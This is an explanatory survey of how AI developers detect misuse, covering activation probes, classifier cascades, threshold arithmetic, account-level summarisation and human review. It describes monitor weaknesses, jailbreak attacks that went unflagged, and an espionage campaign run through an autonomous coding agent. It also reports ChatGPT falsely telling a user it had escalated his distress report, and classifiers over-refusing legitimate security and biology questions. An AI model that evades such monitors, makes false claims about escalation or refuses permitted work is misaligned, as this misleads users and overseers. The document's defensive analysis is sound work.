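*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection's Iris Cyber Probe, which is trained on labels for parts of a conversation. One language model divides each recorded session into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation. A judge model then works through a fixed series of questions about the cyber policy for each chunk. If it can't reach a clear answer, the chunk stays unlabelled. This produced more than a million labelled chunks for training.

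The probe is also *recurrent*, which means it keeps a summary of the conversation, stored as 128 numbers, and updates it at every token. It compresses the 5,120 activations from one of Beam's layers to 64 numbers and combines these with the summary to produce a score. A linear probe has no memory of its own beyond any averaging, although the activations already reflect earlier text. The recurrent probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

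In one artificial test session, a user describes a job as routine "offboarding" for a billing system. The first message only asks the agent to list what is there. A later one asks it to overwrite the payment records with random data so nobody can recover them. The probe did not flag the first message, but it flagged the later one and the agent's command to carry it out. Kimi K3, a large general model that Alfano and colleagues prompted to judge the text, flagged neither.

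Across all the test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of a separate set of harmless but difficult sessions. The gap nearly disappeared when they counted a harmful session as caught if the monitor flagged any part of it, with 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. The probe's main advantage was therefore in finding where the harm occurred, which matters for a system that should interrupt one command and let the rest of the session continue.

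An experiment with the labels supports that explanation. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes on either chunk labels or one label per session. Chunk labels raised the score for finding harmful requests from about 0.64 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes trained on session labels were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

Part of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 probably comes from training. The same judge labelled the training and test data, so the probe had learned from a million examples how that judge applied the policy. Kimi K3 had only a written prompt and one attempt per chunk. The probe also flagged more of the chunks labelled harmless, 10.8% compared with 7.2%, though it stayed ahead at equal false positive rates. Some of those chunks may have been harmful, since a manual check found many in harmful sessions that the judge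 seemed to have mislabelled.

A limit of 5% is tolerable only because the sessions used to set it were hard cases, many of which resembled attacks or involved real security work. At the base rate in the earlier malware example, 400 in a million, flagging 5% of harmless sessions would produce about 50,000 false flags and catch roughly 376 real cases per million sessions, so about one flag in 130 would be correct.

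Ordinary coding work triggers the probe much less often. At the same setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which would still be about 5,600 per million. A stricter setting reduced this to 0.09%, but the share of harmful sessions it caught also fell, from 94.1% to 80.2%. Kimi K3 flagged one of the 3,217 sessions at its looser setting, although it judged each session as a whole while the probe checked every token. Text monitors also did better than the probe on short, isolated requests when the researchers allowed few false flags.

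Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. As in Anthropic's test, the attacker had no feedback from the probe. Even so, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

### What a probe costs in a running service

A probe takes very little computation, but a live service also has to get the model's activations to it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that does this, made by Khatri's company, Wrynx. Serving programs process tokens from many users in one large batch, and the batch changes at every step. The software has to work out which user and text position each row of activations belongs to, copy that row out, and send it to the right probe.

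A developer then chooses whether generation should wait for the probe. If it does, the probe can stop an answer almost immediately, but in vLLM, a widely used serving program, a slow probe delays every user in the batch. If the probe runs alongside generation, nobody waits, but harmful text may appear before the probe finishes. The developer must also decide what to do if a probe takes too long. Khatri suggests letting the answer continue if the probe only monitors quality, and stopping it if the probe is meant to prevent serious harm.

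Alfano and colleagues measured how much a probe slowed Beam when the service held back each token until its score was ready. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on its own graphics processor (GPU), total output fell by only 0.6%. But that GPU was in addition to the four running Beam, so if it did nothing else, output per GPU would fall by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the original four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 4.8% figure is fairer for a developer without spare hardware, and it is still small next to the 25% that a separate Haiku classifier added in Anthropic's earlier example.

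Probes take little compute, which helps explain why developers put them at the start of a longer chain of checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company does this even for its internal agents.

### Does the original computation contain anything extra?

Probes might also catch things that no reader of the transcript could, which is a more ambitious argument for them than cost. A text classifier has only the words, while a probe uses activations from the computation that produced the answer. Those activations might contain evidence that the text doesn't, such as a trace of why the model chose one answer over another.

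Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by giving a model the same conversation twice. In their main experiment, four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The user also hinted at a preferred answer. A monitor then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

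One monitor used activations from the original run. The others used activations recorded afterwards, while the same model read a changed version of the conversation. In one version, the researchers paraphrased the user's text. In another, they kept every word but put the whole exchange into a single message. In a third, they added an instruction stating that the conversation was a replay. The transcripts contained nearly the same information each time, but the later activations did not come from the computation that produced the original answer.

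The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The original activations gave 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model, and the single-message version gave 0.95 to 0.97. Across this experiment and another about malicious instructions hidden in a code contribution, the original activations outperformed the best alternative with every model tested, but by at most 0.014.

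It was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the question changed how the model would have answered without the hint. In those cases the exact wording had affected the model's behaviour, so a later reading of different words was a poorer guide. The original run evidently contains information that the later reading lacks, at least when the behaviour is that sensitive to wording.

Monitoring for policy violations should depend less on this, because the conversation normally shows whether an answer explains how to wipe a company's records, while it may not show how a hint affected a model's opinion. Developers' misuse probes fit this view. Google's probes score a prompt before the model writes an answer. Reflection trained its probe by running recorded sessions through Beam, including sessions written by other models, so many of the training activations came from Beam processing text it had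 not written.

The result from Oldfield and colleagues counts against the idea that a misuse probe works because it has privileged access to what the model was "thinking". A more likely explanation is that the probe uses a large model's understanding of the text. However, the study didn't test misuse, and its monitors were small sets of added weights that could draw on the whole conversation, which makes them more powerful than a linear probe. Every version also used the target model's activations, so the result doesn't show that activations are no better than text.

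If that is right, a developer with a new probe could check last week's stored conversations by running the text through the model again, and would probably lose little accuracy. But it would have to pay for the large model's computation a second time, an expense that a live probe avoids.

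## Chains of classifiers, thresholds and rare violations

A *cascade* combines a classifier that uses little compute, such as a probe, with one that uses more. The first checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the second, which therefore runs on a small part of the traffic.

Developers can also set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly all attacks. A false alarm at this stage adds the cost of a second check, but the user usually notices nothing, whereas a false alarm from a single classifier would block a harmless answer. The low threshold is necessary because the second classifier only checks what the first one flags. If the first flags 95% of violations and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%.

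### What a cascade saves

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. They fine-tuned the first from a model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the second from Haiku 4.5 itself. If running the Haiku classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the smaller classifier takes about 0.33 units to read all traffic, and the Haiku classifier adds 0.10 by reading about a tenth of it. The cascade takes 0.43 units in total, and the smaller classifier uses 77% of that.

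Most of the remaining computation was therefore in the first stage, where a probe needs almost none. In the later production system, a probe screens everything and the Haiku classifier reads about 5.5% of the traffic, for a total of roughly 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction the researchers report. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

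The two-classifier cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier before it. Part of that saving came from the newer second-stage classifier, which would have cut compute threefold on its own.

### Anthropic's production design

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Sonnet writes, a linear probe scores the exchange. If the score stays below the first threshold, nothing else happens. If it rises above the threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the request and answer together and gives its own raw score. The system then combines the two:

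$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The Haiku classifier can overrule the probe, but only if it is confident. In an invented example, the system refuses anything above a 50% probability of harm, and the probe gives a score of 3, which on its own would mean 95%. If the Haiku classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, or 77%, and the system refuses. If it gives −6, the final score is −1.05, or 26%, and the answer continues.

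The researchers tried the system in a *shadow deployment*, in which a new system scores real traffic without changing what users receive. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, so it includes any real violations. The false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, but neither source gives the precision.

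The paper compares four systems, again counting as a serious vulnerability any attack that worked on more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 (2 found) | 0.038% |
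| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Production system, probe then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The drop in computation is the clearest result. The evidence on security is weaker, because the figure for the production system is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries. If that system were as secure as the cascade before it, and each query were an independent attempt, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. If it were as secure as the older design, that chance would have been about 12%. So the production system is probably more secure than the older design, but the test can't show that it is more secure than the other two.

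The counts also come only from a programme that paid people for successful attacks. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier cascade, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The production system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. This difference may not mean much, since the production system guarded a different model and the figures for the other two come from each system's first week of use. The first published classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but the researchers' own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement over the published figure came before the cascade.

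The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives a different headline figure for the same work. It describes the two-classifier cascade as the production system and reports that 0.036% of traffic was refused.

### Why the two classifiers should make different mistakes

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks. Only 1% of attacks get past both if the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, but 10% still do if they always miss the same attacks.

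Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing how different classifiers ranked recorded jailbreak attempts from least to most harmful. The smaller text classifier's ranking agreed with the Haiku classifier's more closely than the probe's did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, and used less compute.

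The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, which inflates the results slightly. However, equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so tuning probably doesn't explain the gain. The probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku, and that alone might lead it to make different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. The experiment covered only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the two classifiers also raise false alarms on different harmless conversations.

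When a system checks the prompt and the answer with similar tools, both checks can miss the same cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports figures that suggest how often this can happen. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, the system caught 87.7% from the prompt, 89.7% from the answer and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point. If "overall" means that at least one check caught the case, independent mistakes would have produced an overall rate of about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity.

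### Deciding which cases to pass on

OpenAI's first stage only sorts conversations by topic, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of an attack. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in that family, OpenAI runs both activation-based and older topic classifiers. Any one of them can send the content to the safety reasoner, so a violation gets past the first stage only if they all miss it.

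A student's question about how viruses copy themselves would therefore probably trigger the reasoner in OpenAI's system, while Anthropic's probe might give it a low score and end the check. OpenAI's approach sends more harmless traffic to an expensive model, but its first stage doesn't have to judge intent. To limit delays, OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoner in the background while the user receives the answer, and steps in if the reasoner finds a problem.

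Neither design is tied to one company or one kind of harm. According to SC Media, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5 also start with an activation probe, followed by a classifier that makes the final decision.

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and sends it to a language model only if it falls in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error score than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse, because Flash also overturned some of the probe's correct decisions.

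A probe's uncertainty is therefore an imperfect reason to consult a larger model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) points out that some of these calls waste computation, and that replacing the probe's score with the larger model's can make the system less safe. Its method sets the rule for passing cases on so that a developer can guarantee either a limit on calls to the larger model or a minimum level of safety performance. Anthropic's weighted average is a simpler precaution that keeps the probe's score in the final decision.

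The width of the middle band also greatly affects cost. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with a threshold of 0.15. With a margin of 0.05 on either side, only borderline cases, those scoring from 0.10 to 0.20, go to the next stage. Widening the margin to 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30, which could be almost all ordinary traffic.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

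False flags outnumber correct ones by an even larger ratio when violations are rarer than in the earlier malware example. The following numbers are invented, except the false positive rate, which is close to the flag rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment.

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are violations. Its classifier catches 90% of the violations and flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. That gives 900 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so the precision is 900 out of 50,900, or about 1.8%.

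Now suppose a second review keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, which raises the precision to about 63%. The second review also misses another 45 violations, so the whole process catches 85.5% instead of 90%.

The same calculation is easier to follow as odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{harmless exchanges}} \times \frac{\text{share of violations flagged}}{\text{share of harmless exchanges flagged}}$$

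Before any check, the odds that an exchange is a violation are about 1 to 100,000. The first classifier multiplies them by 1,800, which is 90% divided by 0.05%, and the second review multiplies them by another 95. A long chain can raise very low odds to good ones, but only if each check adds information. If the second review wrongly flagged exchanges because of the same innocent vocabulary as the first and kept 20% of the false flags, about 10,000 false flags would remain and the precision would be only 8%.

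A classifier's precision depends on how common the violation is as well as on its error rates, so a precision figure for a common harm doesn't apply to a rare one. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new replies in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and graded them automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 would break its rules on sexual content. At those rates, the invented classifier would have a precision of about 13% for harassment and 56% for sexual content, compared with 1.8% for violations that occur once in 100,000 exchanges.

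Very low base rates are also hard to measure. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If a grader wrongly labelled 0.005% of harmless replies as harassment, those errors alone would produce 5 reported cases per 100,000, more than half of OpenAI's estimate.

### False flags on one account

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible to a single user, but heavy users have many exchanges. For someone with 1,000 harmless exchanges, the chance of at least one false flag is

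$$1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

if each error is independent of the others. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4%. This makes repeated flags look like much better evidence than a single one. A rule that examined accounts only after three flags would leave out most users who had been flagged by chance, while someone who made ten real attempts would almost certainly reach three. Among a million harmless users with 1,000 exchanges each, though, about 14,000 would still reach three by chance.

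This calculation's assumption of independence is weak, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly and classifiers make far more mistakes on some subjects than on others. In Google's tests, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless short questions about security and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about it. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports an extreme case, in which Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI.

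Suppose that 1% of users work in security and have 5% of their harmless exchanges flagged, while nobody else is ever flagged. The average is still 0.05%, but each security worker gets about 50 false flags per 1,000 harmless exchanges. Requiring three flags, or even ten, would no longer protect them. Their accounts would look like those of persistent offenders because the classifier kept making the same mistake.

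Errors can also repeat within one conversation. An exchange classifier reads each new answer along with the earlier messages, so an innocent phrase that raised the score early on may raise it again later. Ten flags from one conversation are then much weaker evidence than ten flags from unrelated conversations.

### What moving the threshold costs

Raising a threshold reduces false flags but lets more violations through. The two settings of Reflection's cybersecurity probe, described earlier, show how uneven this trade-off can be. If 400 of a million sessions were harmful and the rest were ordinary coding, the looser setting would catch about 56 more harmful sessions than the stricter one and raise about 4,700 more false flags, or about 85 for each extra harmful session caught.

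Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. In principle, a developer should flag an exchange when its probability of being a violation exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false flag}}{\text{cost of a false flag} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

If missing a request for help with a biological weapon were 10,000 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one, the developer should flag anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being such a request. A precision of 1.8% would then be acceptable, though it would be far too low for a classifier that flags mild insults.

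Google's choice of threshold involves a similar judgement. Its published weights can seem to favour users over security because they apply to error rates, not to individual cases. Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. But if one exchange in 100,000 is a violation, an extra percentage point of false positives affects about 100,000 times as many exchanges as an extra point of misses, so the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false flags. In their overall error score, the researchers also gave false flags on harmless security questions only a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary prompts. They considered occasional mistakes of this kind acceptable, although these repeatedly affect the same users.

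A threshold set on sample data may produce a different refusal rate on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older design and the single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's traffic, both refused a smaller share, and the exchange classifier refused about half as much as the older design.

Developers have recently tended to start with strict safeguards. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users. In its safety document for Fable 5, Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first so that it could release the model sooner, and left precision for later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company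 that routes requests between AI models, as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards' interventions.

False flags can fall because a developer changed its rules or improved its classifier, not only because it raised the threshold. For Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because the company now allows people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. A better classifier can reduce both false flags and missed violations, a higher threshold reduces false flags but misses more violations, and a new rule changes what counts as an error. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how many real violations the system caught before and after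 the change. For the biology update, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

The right threshold also depends on the model. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model is more capable in that area. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

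A developer can also be stricter with some users than with others. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This changes the model's own refusals, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers. If one in 1,000 exchanges from such users were a violation, the invented classifier's precision would rise from 1.8% to about 64%. This improvement depends on the earlier flags being mostly right. If the system had repeatedly flagged a security researcher by mistake, the stricter treatment would lead it to refuse even more of their legitimate requests.

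## Patterns across conversations and review by people

The classifiers and probes described so far evaluate one exchange or one conversation at a time, so they can miss misuse that is visible only across many conversations, like the influence operation described earlier. Someone running a spam network, for example, might ask a model to sign up for a gardening forum, recommend a plant spray, and thank another member for a tip. These requests are a problem only if the same person is posing as forty different members.

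This became more pressing for Anthropic in October 2024, when it launched *computer use*, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer for the user. In tests before the launch, Anthropic found that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam. It developed new ways to detect this and gave itself the option to switch the feature off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

### Summarising the summaries

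In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the hierarchical summarisation method mentioned earlier, in which a model summarises each interaction and the account is then judged from the summaries. Anthropic uses the method to monitor computer use and to look for harmful cyber activity, though the researchers call it early research with room to improve.

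Suppose the gardening spammer has 2,000 interactions in a week, each 5,000 tokens long. That makes 10 million tokens, more than most models can read at once. Summarizing each interaction in 100 tokens would reduce the total to 200,000. The system could then condense each group of 100 summaries into one 300-token summary, leaving 20 group summaries that would fill about ten pages in total.

| What the model reads | What it might write |
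|---|---|
| One interaction | Registered on a gardening forum as "Dana" |
| Another interaction | Posted as "Dana", recommending a plant spray from one shop |
| Another interaction | Logged in as "Colin" and thanked "Dana" for the tip |
| 100 interaction summaries | Ran several forum members who recommend the same shop and agree with each other |
| 20 group summaries | Probable spam network with about 40 invented members |

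The first stage uses nearly all the computation because a model has to read every interaction in full, while the later stages read only about 2% as much text. A developer could therefore save the most computation by using a small model for the first stage, but mistakes there also do the most damage.

The model that writes the first summaries can't predict which details will matter later. If it writes only "helped the user post on a forum", it omits the names Dana and Colin, and the later stages have nothing to connect. It might also leave out that the forum was on the user's own test server, a detail that would suggest the user probably invented the members for innocent software testing.

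OpenAI has published quality scores for the short safety summaries it gives ChatGPT to help it respond better when a risk builds up over time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Factual mistakes would matter more in enforcement, where one wrong sentence could count against a user at every later stage.

Summaries don't require anyone to define the scheme in advance. A model that reads about Dana and Colin can recognise that something is wrong even if the developer has no classifier for fake gardeners. But the method works on one account at a time. If a spammer opened 40 Claude accounts, one for each gardener, each account's summary would look harmless. To catch the scheme, someone would have to notice that all 40 accounts recommend the same small shop.

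### Offline classifiers and investigators

An *offline classifier* checks stored conversations after the user has received the answers. It can't prevent the first harmful answer, but because nobody is waiting for the result, the developer can use a larger model and let it reason at length. The classifier can also use later messages to interpret earlier ones. When somebody discovers a new jailbreak, the developer can search past traffic for it if it has kept the conversations.

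Violations are rare, which is a problem for offline checks too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published error rates for its offline checks, so it's hard to say how much these checks add to the live ones.

Human investigators can start from evidence that no classifier receives. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff compare what they see on the service with industry reports and open-source code, and they watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. If a security company reported that a new phishing scheme used a particular web address, for example, an investigator might search for the same address in Claude traffic. (Anthropic also groups conversations into broad topics to see how people use Claude, but that tool measures general use and doesn't replace an investigation of one account.)

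In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

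They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the harm that resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply factors like these, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and someone who got working malware from Claude but has no known victim scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 1.7 out of a possible 3, so the case stays visible. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

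Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of these, 560 used it to develop malware, but only 54 accounts used it for *lateral movement*, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk (0.27). It also varied little with skill. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

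A monitor that only counted techniques would have underrated the most dangerous attacker in the study, the group behind a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques and got the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let the agent carry out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft, with people stepping in only at a few key moments. Many of the individual commands could have come from a legitimate security tester. The operation stood out for how the agent linked them together, and MITRE ATT&CK has no category for that.

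Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has used these results to expand its classifiers and probes, and is developing ways to detect attacks that an agent carries out over many steps. Improving detection in this way is probably the most useful thing investigations do for live monitoring. An investigator may need days to understand one attack, but a classifier trained on the result can check all later traffic for similar ones.

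The study also reports that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The increase is too large to be chance, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. More thorough summaries alone probably don't explain it, because they should also have increased the number of techniques recorded per account, and the median was 16 in both halves. Anthropic may still have become better at finding dangerous attackers in particular.

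The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and knew enough about to analyse, so it can't show what share of cyber misuse the company detects or how many accounts it banned by mistake. The link between lateral movement and high risk may be partly circular, since the scoring system seems to weight that technique heavily.

### What a reviewer sees and decides

OpenAI's human reviewers judge the flags they receive in context. According to the company's April 2026 account of how it handles potential violence, reviewers have limited access to user information and work in secure systems under confidentiality rules.

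Suppose a user writes, "I'm going to kill my brother when he gets home." If the earlier messages are about a broken games console, the reviewer would probably dismiss the flag or give it a low priority. If the user has also asked how to get into the brother's flat unnoticed, the reviewer could decide that the conversation breaks the rules or suggests real danger. A reviewer who is unsure can send the case for more detailed human review.

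OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for the small subset of cases that suggest serious real-world harm. Staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The investigation may lead to a ban or a report to the police. Reviewers also take part in a separate process for teenagers with linked parental accounts, in which OpenAI may alert the parents to possible signs of acute distress.

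OpenAI keeps its criteria for police reports flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a time to ChatGPT. That seems sensible, since a rule that required all three would miss many real threats. But flexible criteria also make it more likely that two reviewers will judge the same conversation differently.

Users can't rely on a chatbot to pass their reports to a human reviewer. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he was saving the world. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, calls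 these false promises.

Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could apparently recognise the problem, but that helps only if the company looks for it and acts on what it finds. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while some users were having conversations like these, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

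### How much people can read

OpenAI's April description doesn't give the number of reviewers or how long a flag waits. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes an earlier company statement that calls the reviewers who handle threats to other people a "small team". *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a different job, in which people read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

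Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is much less reassuring than OpenAI's own account. It describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Sarah, who used to do this kind of work, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. The two accounts could both be true, since trained staff may well assess flagged conversations, as OpenAI says, and still get to some of them too late to help.

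Suppose the 100 million exchanges in the earlier example all arrive in one day, and each reviewer spends three minutes on a flag and so can check 160 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing the first classifier's 50,900 flags would take about 318 people. The second automated check leaves only 1,355 flags, which nine people could review.

With eight reviewers instead of nine, the team would clear 1,280 flags a day and leave 75 unread. After a year, the backlog would be about 27,000 flags, and a new flag would wait three weeks if the team worked through them in order. Putting urgent cases first helps only when the software can identify them, so a veiled threat with a low score might wait longest.

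Mental health crises would be even harder to review one by one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). Reading one conversation a week from each of them, at three minutes per conversation, would take 700 full-time reviewers. OpenAI doesn't say it tries to do this, and many of those conversations probably break no rule. It also hasn't disclosed how it detects delusions, so nobody outside the company can check the estimate.

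User reports are another possible source of cases, but some evidence suggests that OpenAI rarely answers them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, counted replies to reports of harmful content. Staff may have read some of these reports without replying, so the count is weak evidence about whether reports are reviewed.

### Do reviewers agree?

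Developers often use people's judgements as the correct answers when they train or test a classifier. If two reviewers often decide the same case differently, some of the classifier's apparent mistakes are disagreements between people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how often its reviewers agree on live cases, or how often they overturn a classifier's flag. The nearest evidence is the high agreement between human experts and the labels in *SafePyramid*. But its conversations were artificial and came with a written policy and a fixed set of rules, so judging them was probably easier than deciding whether a stranger is serious about a threat.

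Even if a company did publish an agreement rate, it could look high just because most of the sample was harmless, as in OpenAI's 2022 audits. Statisticians often use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each kept their own number of positive decisions but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

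Suppose two reviewers agree on 92% of cases. If each finds a violation in 5% of cases, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.16, which is poor. If each finds a violation in 63% of cases, the precision after both automated checks in the earlier example, they would agree about 53% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.83, which is good.

A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict before judging a borderline case, such as "violation, high confidence", may agree with it because of that, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. A developer could measure this effect by hiding the verdict from reviewers in a random sample of cases.

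Reviewers who see only flagged cases also can't discover what the classifier missed. In the earlier example, the first classifier misses 100 violations in about 100 million exchanges, or one in a million. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges, they would have about a 1% chance of finding a violation. Random checks are nearly useless for finding violations this rare, so a developer has to rely more on investigators, outside reports and people paid to attack the system.

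## Changed answers, warnings, bans and appeals

After a flag, and sometimes a human review, the developer decides what to do. The options range from changing one answer to permanently closing the account. The table lists the steps that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, from mild to severe.

| Step | Who or what decides | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions steer the answer | A classifier | Anthropic describes no notice |
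| A weaker model answers | A classifier | The app names the model that answered |
| The system blocks the answer | A classifier, or OpenAI's safety reasoner | The answer stops; Anthropic's API also returns a reason |
| Claude ends the chat | Claude itself | The chat accepts no more messages |
| Warning | Automated systems, staff or both | A message, usually by email at OpenAI |
| Limits on speed or features | Automated systems, staff or both | Neither company promises a notice |
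| Identity or age check | Anthropic asks and an outside firm checks | A request for proof, not always with a specific reason |
| Suspension | Automated systems, staff or both | OpenAI "may" give details and reasons |
| Permanent ban | Automated systems, staff or both | As for a suspension; the user can appeal |

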